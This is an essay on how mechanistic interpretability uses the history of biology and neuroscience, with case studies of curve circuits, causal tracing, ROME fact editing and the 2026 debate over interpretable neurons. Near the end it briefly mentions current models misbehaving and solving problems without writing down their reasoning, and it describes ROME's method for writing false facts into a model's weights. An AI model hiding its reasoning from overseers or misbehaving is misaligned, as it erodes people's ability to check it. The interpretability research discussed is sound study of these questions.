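Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that new fields have often begun when scientists could suddenly see the world in more detail. Microscopes revealed cells, and cell biology followed. The team, then at OpenAI, suggests that visualizations of neural networks might start a new field in the same way, if researchers were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and their connections.

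They take their second example from Theodor Schwann, the German physiologist who helped to found cell theory. In 1839, according to their summary, Schwann made three claims:

1. The cell is the unit of structure, physiology and organization in living things.
2. The cell is both a distinct entity and a building block of organisms.
3. Cells form freely, much as crystals do.

Biologists still accept Schwann's first two claims. His third, about how cells form, was "horribly wrong", since new cells come from the division of existing ones. Olah and colleagues still think it is valuable to state a strong version of a belief, even if it may be false. Like Schwann, they make three claims, which are speculative: networks consist of understandable features, such as detectors for curves or floppy ears; weights connect these features into circuits that carry out meaningful algorithms; and similar features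 and circuits form in different networks.

Olah and colleagues say in a note that the summary they use of Schwann's claims appears in many biology textbooks, and that they could not find its original source.

The story about microscopes compresses the history. Robert Hooke published his drawings of cells in 1665, 174 years before Schwann's book, so seeing cells did not quickly lead to a science of them. In course slides on his UC San Diego website, Bechtel tells students that microscopy played a major role in the discovery of cells but "was not sufficient". Early lenses distorted the image, and observers could not easily tell real structures from artifacts of the instrument.

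Researchers have a similar problem with pictures that are supposed to show what a neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues deal with it better in their research than in their account of history. They give seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves, and only one relies on the images they synthesize to excite a neuron as much as possible.

Popular accounts disagree about what Schwann's mistake was. An article in Hektoen International states that Schwann and the botanist Matthias Schleiden thought new cells formed from the crystallized remains of old nuclei. It also credits them with quickly recognizing the importance of the nucleus in mitosis, although biologists did not describe mitosis until decades later. The historian Dröscher (2026) connects Schwann's comparison with crystals to a way of thinking that started from atoms and molecules and worked up to whole organisms. If that is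 right, the third claim was part of a larger theory of life rather than an isolated guess.

None of this undermines Olah and colleagues' limited point. They need only one scientist who made a lasting claim and a false one together, and Schwann is one. His example does not show that bold claims usually help a science, because textbooks rarely mention the people whose bold claims were all wrong.

The essay reached many newcomers to the field. Perrin Walker narrated it for AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, recommended it in a 2020 post also titled *Zoom In*, saying that researchers might be able to build a field on claims this specific and testable.

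### Philosophers who borrow the terms without the cases

Bechtel and Richardson's book has entered discussions of interpretability mainly through other philosophers. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems the way biologists study organisms. Many existing methods explain a single decision, for instance by highlighting the part of a picture that most affected it. Kästner and Crook want researchers to explain how the whole system works, so they can predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations.

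Interpretability researchers cite *Discovering Complexity* for the terms "decomposition" and "localisation", for the idea that systems can be more or less decomposable, and as evidence that biologists have succeeded with complicated systems before. They do not discuss Krebs, Gall or Broca.

Their main case comes from interpretability itself. Olah's team studied a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. According to Kästner and Crook, the researchers sorted neurons into families by what they responded to, traced the connections between them, and ruled out that the neurons recognized only particular curved objects. One researcher then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, and it responded much like the original. Kästner and Crook call this last step recomposition and regard it as a severe test of the explanation.

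In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza (2024) borrows the same terms and also uses the curve circuit. Rabiza's second case is an Anthropic study of a small language model. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that describes the activity of many neurons as a combination of simpler patterns. From a layer of 512 neurons, they obtained more than 4,000 patterns, including ones for legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences.

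Rabiza adopts Bechtel and Richardson's order of research: characterize the behaviour, divide it into operations, assign the operations to parts, and then, if possible, rebuild the mechanism. Krebs's notebooks cast doubt on the idea that hypotheses progress from simple to complex, but not on identifying an operation before looking for the part that performs it. Neither Rabiza nor Kästner and Crook build on the distinction between direct and complex localization, the part of the scheme that depends most on the case histories.

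Both works do appeal to past successes in biology. Kästner and Crook consider the worry that people may lack the concepts to describe what a network has learned. They reply that the entire history of the life sciences shows how well people can characterize unfamiliar and complex domains, and cite Bechtel and Richardson's book in support. Rabiza writes that the mechanistic approach has been "highly successful" in biology and neuroscience, and sees no reason in principle why it could not be as fruitful for AI.

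The hand-picked episodes in *Discovering Complexity* show that people can sometimes explain very complicated systems, but not that they usually can. The book is also an odd source for Kästner and Crook to cite for their optimism, because it argues that direct localizations seldom survive, although a science can discard most of its first guesses and still succeed.

Kästner and Crook have a better argument that does not depend on history. Critics object that neuroscientists still do not understand the brain. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers know a neural network's architecture, training data and all its weights, and can perform almost any experiment on it. Broca, by comparison, had two brains to study and did not want to cut them.

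The curve circuit has become a case history too, and the questions historians ask about Krebs also apply to it. Two philosophical works use it as their main success story. Rabiza points out that the study covered ten neurons in the fifth of the network's 22 layers, so we may learn little from it about how the rest works. A historian might also ask whether the team worked in the order the published account suggests. The blogger elsiejang1, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, recommends that philosophers work alongside AI researchers and write the history of the field as it happens. They could then record why someone tried an experiment before that person forgot, as Krebs may have forgotten why he tried ornithine.

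### What writers take from neuroscience and psychology

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, use history mainly as a warning. They complain that many researchers find a component that affects a network's behaviour and treat the finding as an explanation, without saying what the component does. Hughlings Jackson raised a similar objection about speech in the nineteenth century, but Vilas and colleagues take their examples from recent neuroscience.

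One of these examples is close to Broca's work on speech, though Vilas and colleagues don't name him. They write that neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits were involved in speech, but understood the parts better only after someone proposed the computational steps. They cite a 2007 paper by Gregory Hickok and David Poeppel. Poeppel is also one of Vilas's co-authors, so this is partly a scientist's account of progress in his own field.

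The example simplifies the history, because Wernicke had already proposed steps in 1874. But the correction supports the lesson, since his diagram was useful because it showed what the areas did.

Their other main example is the effort to map all the connections in the brain. Supporters of projects such as the Human Connectome Project expected a detailed enough map to lead to explanations of mental abilities. Vilas and colleagues quote a critic who said such approaches "overpromised and underdelivered". They say this happened because a circuit rarely corresponds to exactly one mental operation, and because researchers who try to work without a theory still have to choose what to measure.

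Vilas and colleagues direct this warning at researchers who hope to understand networks by starting from the smallest parts, as Olah has recommended. The two groups have drawn nearly opposite advice from the life sciences. Olah and colleagues cite the microscope as a reason to zoom in, while Vilas and colleagues cite the connectome as a reason to work on several levels at once. The history of biology is long enough to contain a good example for either view, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one example.

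Vilas and colleagues also suggest an order of research, adapted from the neuroscientists David Marr and Tomaso Poggio. Researchers should define the ability they want to explain, propose an algorithm for it, identify the basic operations the algorithm needs, and then find the parts that carry them out. They should revise each answer as they learn more about the others. Vilas and colleagues, citing a 2007 work by Bechtel, say localization can help at the last stage by narrowing down which operations are possible.

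*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) cites Bechtel's later work but not *Discovering Complexity*, and discusses no historical episode in detail. It questions the assumption that a network has one true decomposition. For example, a single pattern found by a sparse autoencoder may split into several when the researcher sets the autoencoder to produce more patterns. Many researchers treat this as a sign that they have not yet found the real parts. Williams and colleagues reply that biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is real, and that the best way to divide a network may depend on what one wants to do with it.

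This is a reasonable use of biology because it depends on how biologists generally work, not on what any one of them did. Williams and colleagues also recommend books in which Lindley Darden and the philosopher Carl Craver set out strategies for discovering mechanisms. Readers who follow that advice will rely on case histories at second hand, so Millstein's doubt about Darden's cases applies to those readers too. If lessons from genetics may not carry over to ecology, they may not carry over to language models either.

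Other writers compare interpretability with psychology's move away from behaviourism. For much of the early twentieth century, behaviourists explained what people and animals did by stimuli and responses. From the 1950s, more psychologists began to explain it by what happens in the mind. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) compare this change to the shift from explaining a network's behaviour to interpreting its representations and algorithms. Williams and colleagues quote a similar comparison from a 2024 review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, but think it misleading to treat the study of behaviour and the study of mechanisms as opposed, because researchers need careful observations of behaviour to know what a mechanism has to explain.

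Some writers draw on theories of science more than on its history. The post by elsiejang1 discusses Lee Sharkey's analysis of interpretability in terms of Kuhn's paradigms, the shared assumptions and methods of a mature science. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must be causal and falsifiable, among other things.

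### Is interpretability a new phrenology?

None of these writers bases an argument on phrenology. But it is an obvious comparison to make when someone labels a neuron a "dog detector", and Uttal had already compared brain imaging to phrenology in 2001. The comparison combines several accusations, some fairer than others.

A critic might mean that researchers assign a whole ability to one part. Some of the studies that Vilas and colleagues criticize do this, but Olah and colleagues describe how a network detects a dog's head by combining detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue. This is a complex localization, unlike anything Gall proposed.

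Or the critic might mean that researchers decide what they will find before they look, as Gall did with his faculties. This is a risk for anyone who starts with a human concept and searches a network for it, but less of a risk for people who start with the neurons. Olah and colleagues found neurons that respond when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other does not, apparently because this helps locate the edge of an object against a blurred background. They had not expected such a detector and at first found it confusing.

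The most useful version of the accusation is that a researcher can repeat Gall's mistake by looking only at the pictures that excite a neuron most. Suppose a collection includes 1,000 pictures of dogs, and nine of the ten pictures that most excite a neuron are among them. The neuron may hardly respond to the other 991 dogs, and it may also respond to something else, so "dog detector" could be the wrong label. For example, Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

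To avoid Gall's mistake, researchers have to test cases in which a neuron should stay quiet if its label is correct. Olah and colleagues tested curve neurons this way by showing the network straight lines and sharp corners, which did not strongly excite them. The comparison with phrenology is therefore a fair criticism of particular studies but does not describe the whole field well. It is wrong if it means that researchers infer what is inside from the outside, as Gall did with skulls, because they can inspect and change the network's weights directly.

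### How much depends on Krebs, Gall and Broca?

| Work | Historical material | Main sources for it | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah and colleagues | Microscopes; Schwann's cell theory | Biology textbooks | Illustrates bold conjecture; suggests starting with small parts |
| Kästner and Crook | The life sciences in general | Philosophers, including Bechtel and Richardson | Vocabulary; order of research; evidence of past success |
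| Rabiza | The life sciences in general | Philosophers, including Bechtel and Richardson | Vocabulary; order of research |
| Vilas and colleagues | Speech circuits; brain mapping | Neuroscientists and philosophers | Warning; order of research |
| Williams and colleagues | Levels of explanation in biology | Philosophers, including Bechtel | Vocabulary; warning |

No work in the table relies on the stories of Krebs, Buchner, Gall, Flourens or Broca, and none uses history to estimate how often localization fails. This greatly weakens the objection that simplified case histories have misled interpretability researchers. Researchers who cite Bechtel and Richardson have mostly taken definitions from them, and a mistake about Broca's dates would not make a definition of localization worse.

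Researchers who develop new methods may have less need of these stories. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) opens with the problem that Bechtel and Richardson studied, stating that "it is not obvious how best to decompose neural networks" into parts. The paper justifies its approach by the shortcomings of earlier methods, many of which divide up a network's activations, the numbers its neurons produce for a particular input. The new method divides up the parameters, which include the weights and stay the same for every input. A footnote adds that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy examples. Bechtel and Richardson would have recognized this as the question of whether the system is decomposable at all.

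However, citations are an imperfect guide to influence. A researcher who once read that scientists first attribute a function to one centre and later to a network might expect research on language models to follow the same course, and would have no reason to cite Broca.

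## Which uses of history fail when the history is wrong?

Someone who expects research on language models to move from one centre to a network is using the history of neuroscience as a template. The historians' corrections suggest an argument against doing this:

1. A researcher uses a past case to decide what to expect or do when studying a neural network.
2. The account of the case is inaccurate.
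3. Advice that rests on an inaccurate account is unreliable.
4. The researcher therefore has no good reason to follow the advice.

The third step is too strong. Gregory's warning about the resistor would be just as sound if nobody had ever taken one out of a radio. An inaccuracy matters only if the advice depends on the part of the story that is wrong, and the five uses of a case depend on different things.

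| Use | What has to be true | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | The case is an example of the idea | Anachronism, if the scientist never made the claim in question |
| Warning | A competent researcher could make the mistake, for the reason given | Omission of whatever caused the mistake |
| Vocabulary | The term has a clear definition | None of the four kinds, unless the definition relies on the case |
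| Order of research | The steps came in that order, for those reasons, and the order helped | Reordering, or compression that hides a change of direction |
| Frequency | The cases are a fair sample | Omission of whole cases |

### Illustrations, warnings and vocabulary

A historical example used to illustrate an idea doesn't have to be accurate in every detail, since an invented example could also illustrate it, but it does have to be an example of the idea. Broca is a poor illustration of a direct localization of language because he localized only articulation. Describing him as looking for "the language centre" attributes a later question to him. A writer can illustrate direct localization with Buchner instead, because he did assign fermentation to a single substance. Why he and his brother wanted the yeast juice doesn't matter for this purpose.

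A history used as a warning must correctly identify why the mistake happened. The familiar account, in which Flourens's experiments refuted Gall, fails to do this. Its lesson would be that removing parts of a system exposes false localizations, but it omits that Flourens's slices would have damaged all of Gall's supposed organs at once. A researcher who didn't know this could repeat the mistake by weakening every neuron in a layer of a neural network by 10%, then 20%, and so on. If all the network's abilities declined together, that would not show that the layer works as a unit.

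The longer history of fermentation also contains a better warning than the short one. Biochemists misjudged hexosediphosphate because they tested it in yeast juice, which lacked some of the enzymes in living yeast. Someone who studies a component of a network outside its usual setting could misjudge it in the same way.

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) draw a warning from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. If an analyst tests 10,000 places, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, about ten will appear active by chance.

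Readers can check that arithmetic even if they doubt the salmon story. Méloux and colleagues also have direct evidence that the problem occurs in interpretability, where several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The salmon makes the warning memorable, but the evidence from networks gives researchers a reason to act on it. Neither shows how often the mistake happens, which researchers would need to know to decide how much effort to spend avoiding it.

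Vocabulary depends least on accurate history. "Direct localization" would mean the same thing if Gall had never lived. But someone who learned the term as the name of an early stage could wrongly infer that something more complex must replace any finding called a direct localization. That is a claim about the order of research and needs separate support.

### What an order of research needs

A researcher might take from the history of biology the advice to start with one part and add others when the simple hypothesis fails. The cases support this advice only if scientists proceeded in that order, for the reasons given, and the order helped them.

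Krebs's case fails the first requirement, since he tested a cycle before he spent more than a year on a linear alternative. The fermentation case meets it only in part. Biochemists accepted a single enzyme before they accepted a system, but they passed over an early proposal of several enzymes because it was linked to the protoplasm theory. Their reason for doing so gives someone studying a network no reason to put off a complex hypothesis. Broca's discovery about the left hemisphere, which no division of speech had predicted, also counts against advice to divide an activity into operations before looking for the parts that perform them.

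The last requirement is harder to meet, even with a perfect historical record. Showing that an order of steps helped would require comparing scientists who followed it with scientists who did not. Krebs found the citric acid cycle by a route other than the recommended one, and we cannot know whether he would have found it sooner by another.

The advice might still be good for reasons unrelated to these cases. Ylikoski's argument that researchers learn more from the failure of a simple hypothesis applies to a language model as well as to yeast, so a researcher who relies on it can ignore the dispute about Krebs.

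Claims about frequency depend on how the author chose the cases, so correcting the details of a case does not make them more reliable. Even with a complete count of localization claims about brains and cells, applying it to trained networks would require a reason to think that the networks are decomposable to a similar degree. The only good way to find that out is to study networks, and researchers who have done so no longer need the count.

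### How researchers traced facts through a language model

A series of experiments on how language models recall facts shows what a template could have added to such research. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through successive layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token separately.

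Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know where a model recalls, for example, that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using a method they called causal tracing. For each fact, they ran the model in three ways:

1. They gave it the prompt and recorded all its internal states.
2. They added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer.
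3. They added the noise again, but restored one internal state to its value from the first run.

If restoring a state brings back "Seattle", that state probably carries information the model needs. The measure of its importance, called the indirect effect, is

P(correct answer, with noise and the state restored) − P(correct answer, with noise).

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, or nearly half. Restoring only the MLPs' contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in a range of middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that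 any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well.

They then tried to change facts by editing one MLP. Their method, ROME, treats a matrix of weights *W* as a memory. Multiplying *W* by a vector *k*, which represents the subject, retrieves a vector *v*, which represents what the model knows about it. To insert a new fact, ROME replaces *W* with a matrix *Ŵ* such that

*Ŵk* = *v*\*,

where *v*\* represents the new fact, while disturbing the rest of the memory as little as possible.

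Meng and colleagues tested this on 7,500 false statements. After editing, the model preferred the false answer to the true one almost always, including for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should have left alone, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. For example, when they changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model described Curie working with a physician but still called Robert Millikan an astronomer. On average, edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stores facts there.

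### Why tracing did not show where to edit

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compares tracing and editing one fact at a time, because an average can hide what happens to individual facts. It uses 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gets right. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and a related method usually edit. If a fact's location determines where to change it, an edit to layer 6 should work better on facts that tracing places in layer 6.

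The tracing effect at a layer did not predict how well an edit there would succeed. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

ROME had an average success score above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which may have left little for tracing to explain. They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of only 58.5% of the variation. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, the task most like tracing itself.

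Hase and colleagues think that finding where a model carries a piece of information is a different problem from finding the best place to change its output, so they did not conclude that the tracing results were false. The distinction fits Meng and colleagues' earlier conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact. If that is right, successfully writing a new fact into one of those layers does not show that the old fact was there.

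Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried every layer to find the best one to edit. They found that one fixed layer often works nearly as well as the best layer for each fact. On a set of biographical facts, GPT-2 XL scored 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer and 0.69 with the layer chosen by causal tracing. This comparison favored the fixed layer because they chose it using the same facts, but they found that layers chosen on other data also worked well.

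Tracing results can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris in layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the researchers phrased the sentence. We can't tell from one landmark how common such shifts are, but a difference of eight layers makes it hard to say where the model stores this fact.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation for the mismatch that Hase and colleagues found. They gave a model a prompt about Angela Merkel's mother tongue and, in as many layers as they could, replaced its processing of "Angela Merkel" with its processing of "Bill Gates". The layers they left unchanged formed a route that still led to "German", and they could not replace any more of them without losing that answer. Across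 2,000 facts in each model, the average route used about six of the 32 layers in LLaMA 3.1 8B and about eight of the 36 in Qwen3 8B. Many routes had gaps between their layers. On this view, an edit succeeds if it changes a necessary layer, which need not be where the model stores the fact.

Hochman and colleagues also found a second route, through deeper layers, for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. They could not tell whether the models use this second route when nobody intervenes. If they do, disabling the first route might leave the answer unchanged, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the first route had no role.

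Nobody has shown that the original tracing results were wrong. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in models that fill in hidden words in stages instead of writing from left to right. They found the same site as Meng and colleagues, in early-to-middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, though the effect was weaker and more spread out. The best layers for editing overlapped with this site but didn't match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose them by trial. *Moir* (2026) still uses causal tracing to choose which six adjacent layers to edit in each model.

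### What would a template have added?

This episode is easy to retell as the usual history of localization, but that version gets several things wrong. It says that researchers found in 2022 that facts are in one layer, that others refuted them in 2023, and that by 2026 everyone knew that facts are spread through the network. In fact, Meng and colleagues named a range of layers and gave MLPs and attention different operations, so they proposed a complex localization from the start. Hase and colleagues did not refute the claim about where the model carries information, and researchers in 2026 disagree about how useful tracing is.

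A template based on that version would have led researchers in 2022 to expect that the first localization would turn out to be incomplete. That expectation was correct, but almost any result would have fitted it. The template gave no reason to expect that tracing would fail to predict where editing worked best, and it could not have indicated which layers to edit. Researchers learned both by running the experiments.

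Hughlings Jackson's warning against confusing the site of the damage with the site of speech would have been more useful, because it is more specific. A researcher who remembered it in 2022 might have asked sooner whether changing an answer by editing a layer shows where the model had stored the original fact. The researcher would have had to adapt the warning somewhat, because causal tracing relies on restoring a state as well as doing damage. They could also have learned much the same lesson from Gregory's radio example, without knowing any nineteenth-century neurology.

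Short accounts of Broca's work omit the best precedent for Hase and colleagues' design. In August 1861 Broca proposed to compare individual patients, and he specified in advance what each pattern of damage would mean for localization. This was a good test, but an account in which Broca simply finds the language centre gives a modern researcher nothing to copy.

### The neurons that researchers had given up on

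Researchers have also changed their minds about whether single neurons are worth studying. Anthropic (2023) described the neuron as an unnatural unit for human understanding because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things, like the neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

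In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Some of it had appeared in *Zoom In*, which Cammarata helped write. One circuit in that paper seemed to show a network storing a car detector by spreading it across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination back out. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also thinks the famous neuron responds to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share.

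Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is the positive or negative direction of a neuron's activity, so each neuron has two. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who watched it develop would see one job that had grown, but the finished neuron alone might seem to have several unrelated jobs.

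Others had reached similar conclusions by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had reported in January that describing a model's activity takes no more neurons than autoencoder features. In a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues found that one can describe neurons concisely and predict when they will fire.

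Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. From its inputs alone, the neuron seems to mix computer security with the Bible, but its output is simple. The name "John" does not appear in an automated description of when the neuron fires.

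A neuron can have one clear function even when the model needs many neurons to do anything interesting, so these results do not support Gall's view. Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. They describe facts as distributed but still readable. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons chosen for their meaning generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose.

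Critics also doubt that readable neurons make a whole model easy to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep a model's predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so the number that must stay active is about 20 times greater. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

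Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, since one can read individual words in a language without understanding its books. Whoever is closer, the change of opinion exposes another weakness in using past failures to predict how localized a network is. Cammarata mentions a 2023 OpenAI project that could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Someone could have used that figure as a complete and unselected record of attempts to interpret neurons, and concluded that nearly all neurons are unintelligible. If Cammarata is right, that conclusion would have been wrong even though the sample was fair. A failed attempt to localize something reflects the researcher's tools and definitions as well as the system, and counting failures cannot separate these influences. The increase between the two percentages doesn't measure a change in the neurons either, because they come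 from different models and standards.

### The best reply for the historians

Historians could accept all this and still say that tidy stories do harm. Few researchers would base a research plan on the history of fermentation, but many pick up a general sense of how science goes. If in every story they hear a simple hypothesis fails instructively and leads to a better one, they may expect their own work to go the same way. They may then abandon a problem that has stalled, as Krebs's did for more than two years. They may also see a return to an older idea, such as the return to neurons in 2026, as a step back to a stage the field had outgrown.

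Tidy stories also tend to leave out instruments. Cammarata blames weak tools for much of the confusion about neurons, and says that improvements made to network design for other reasons also made networks easier to interpret. Munich's yeast played a similar part in Buchner's success. A researcher who had heard only that Buchner's idea proved better than his opponents' might look for a better idea when the problem was the equipment.

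A history can also mislead by leaving out institutional reasons for a change in research. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into parts, but had shifted over the past year towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by current models and the worry that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. The update appeared ten days after Shone and Dunlap's evidence that neurons are easier to read than researchers had thought. A later writer who left out the company's needs might conclude that the team changed course because decomposition had failed.

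A story that follows one question throughout can also hide that people were asking different ones. When Broca presented Leborgne's brain, most members of his society were arguing about brain size. Similarly, in the experiments on facts, some researchers wanted to know where a model carries information and others wanted to change its output. Anyone who assumes they all had the same question will read the 2023 result as a refutation of the 2022 one.

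This reply is stronger than the original argument because it doesn't require researchers to copy a template step by step. But it assumes that people who learn tidy histories come to expect tidy research, a psychological claim that the historical cases cannot establish. An experiment might establish it by giving some researchers Bechtel's page on the citric acid cycle and others an account that includes the four years of false starts, then showing both groups the same stalled project and asking whether they would continue it.
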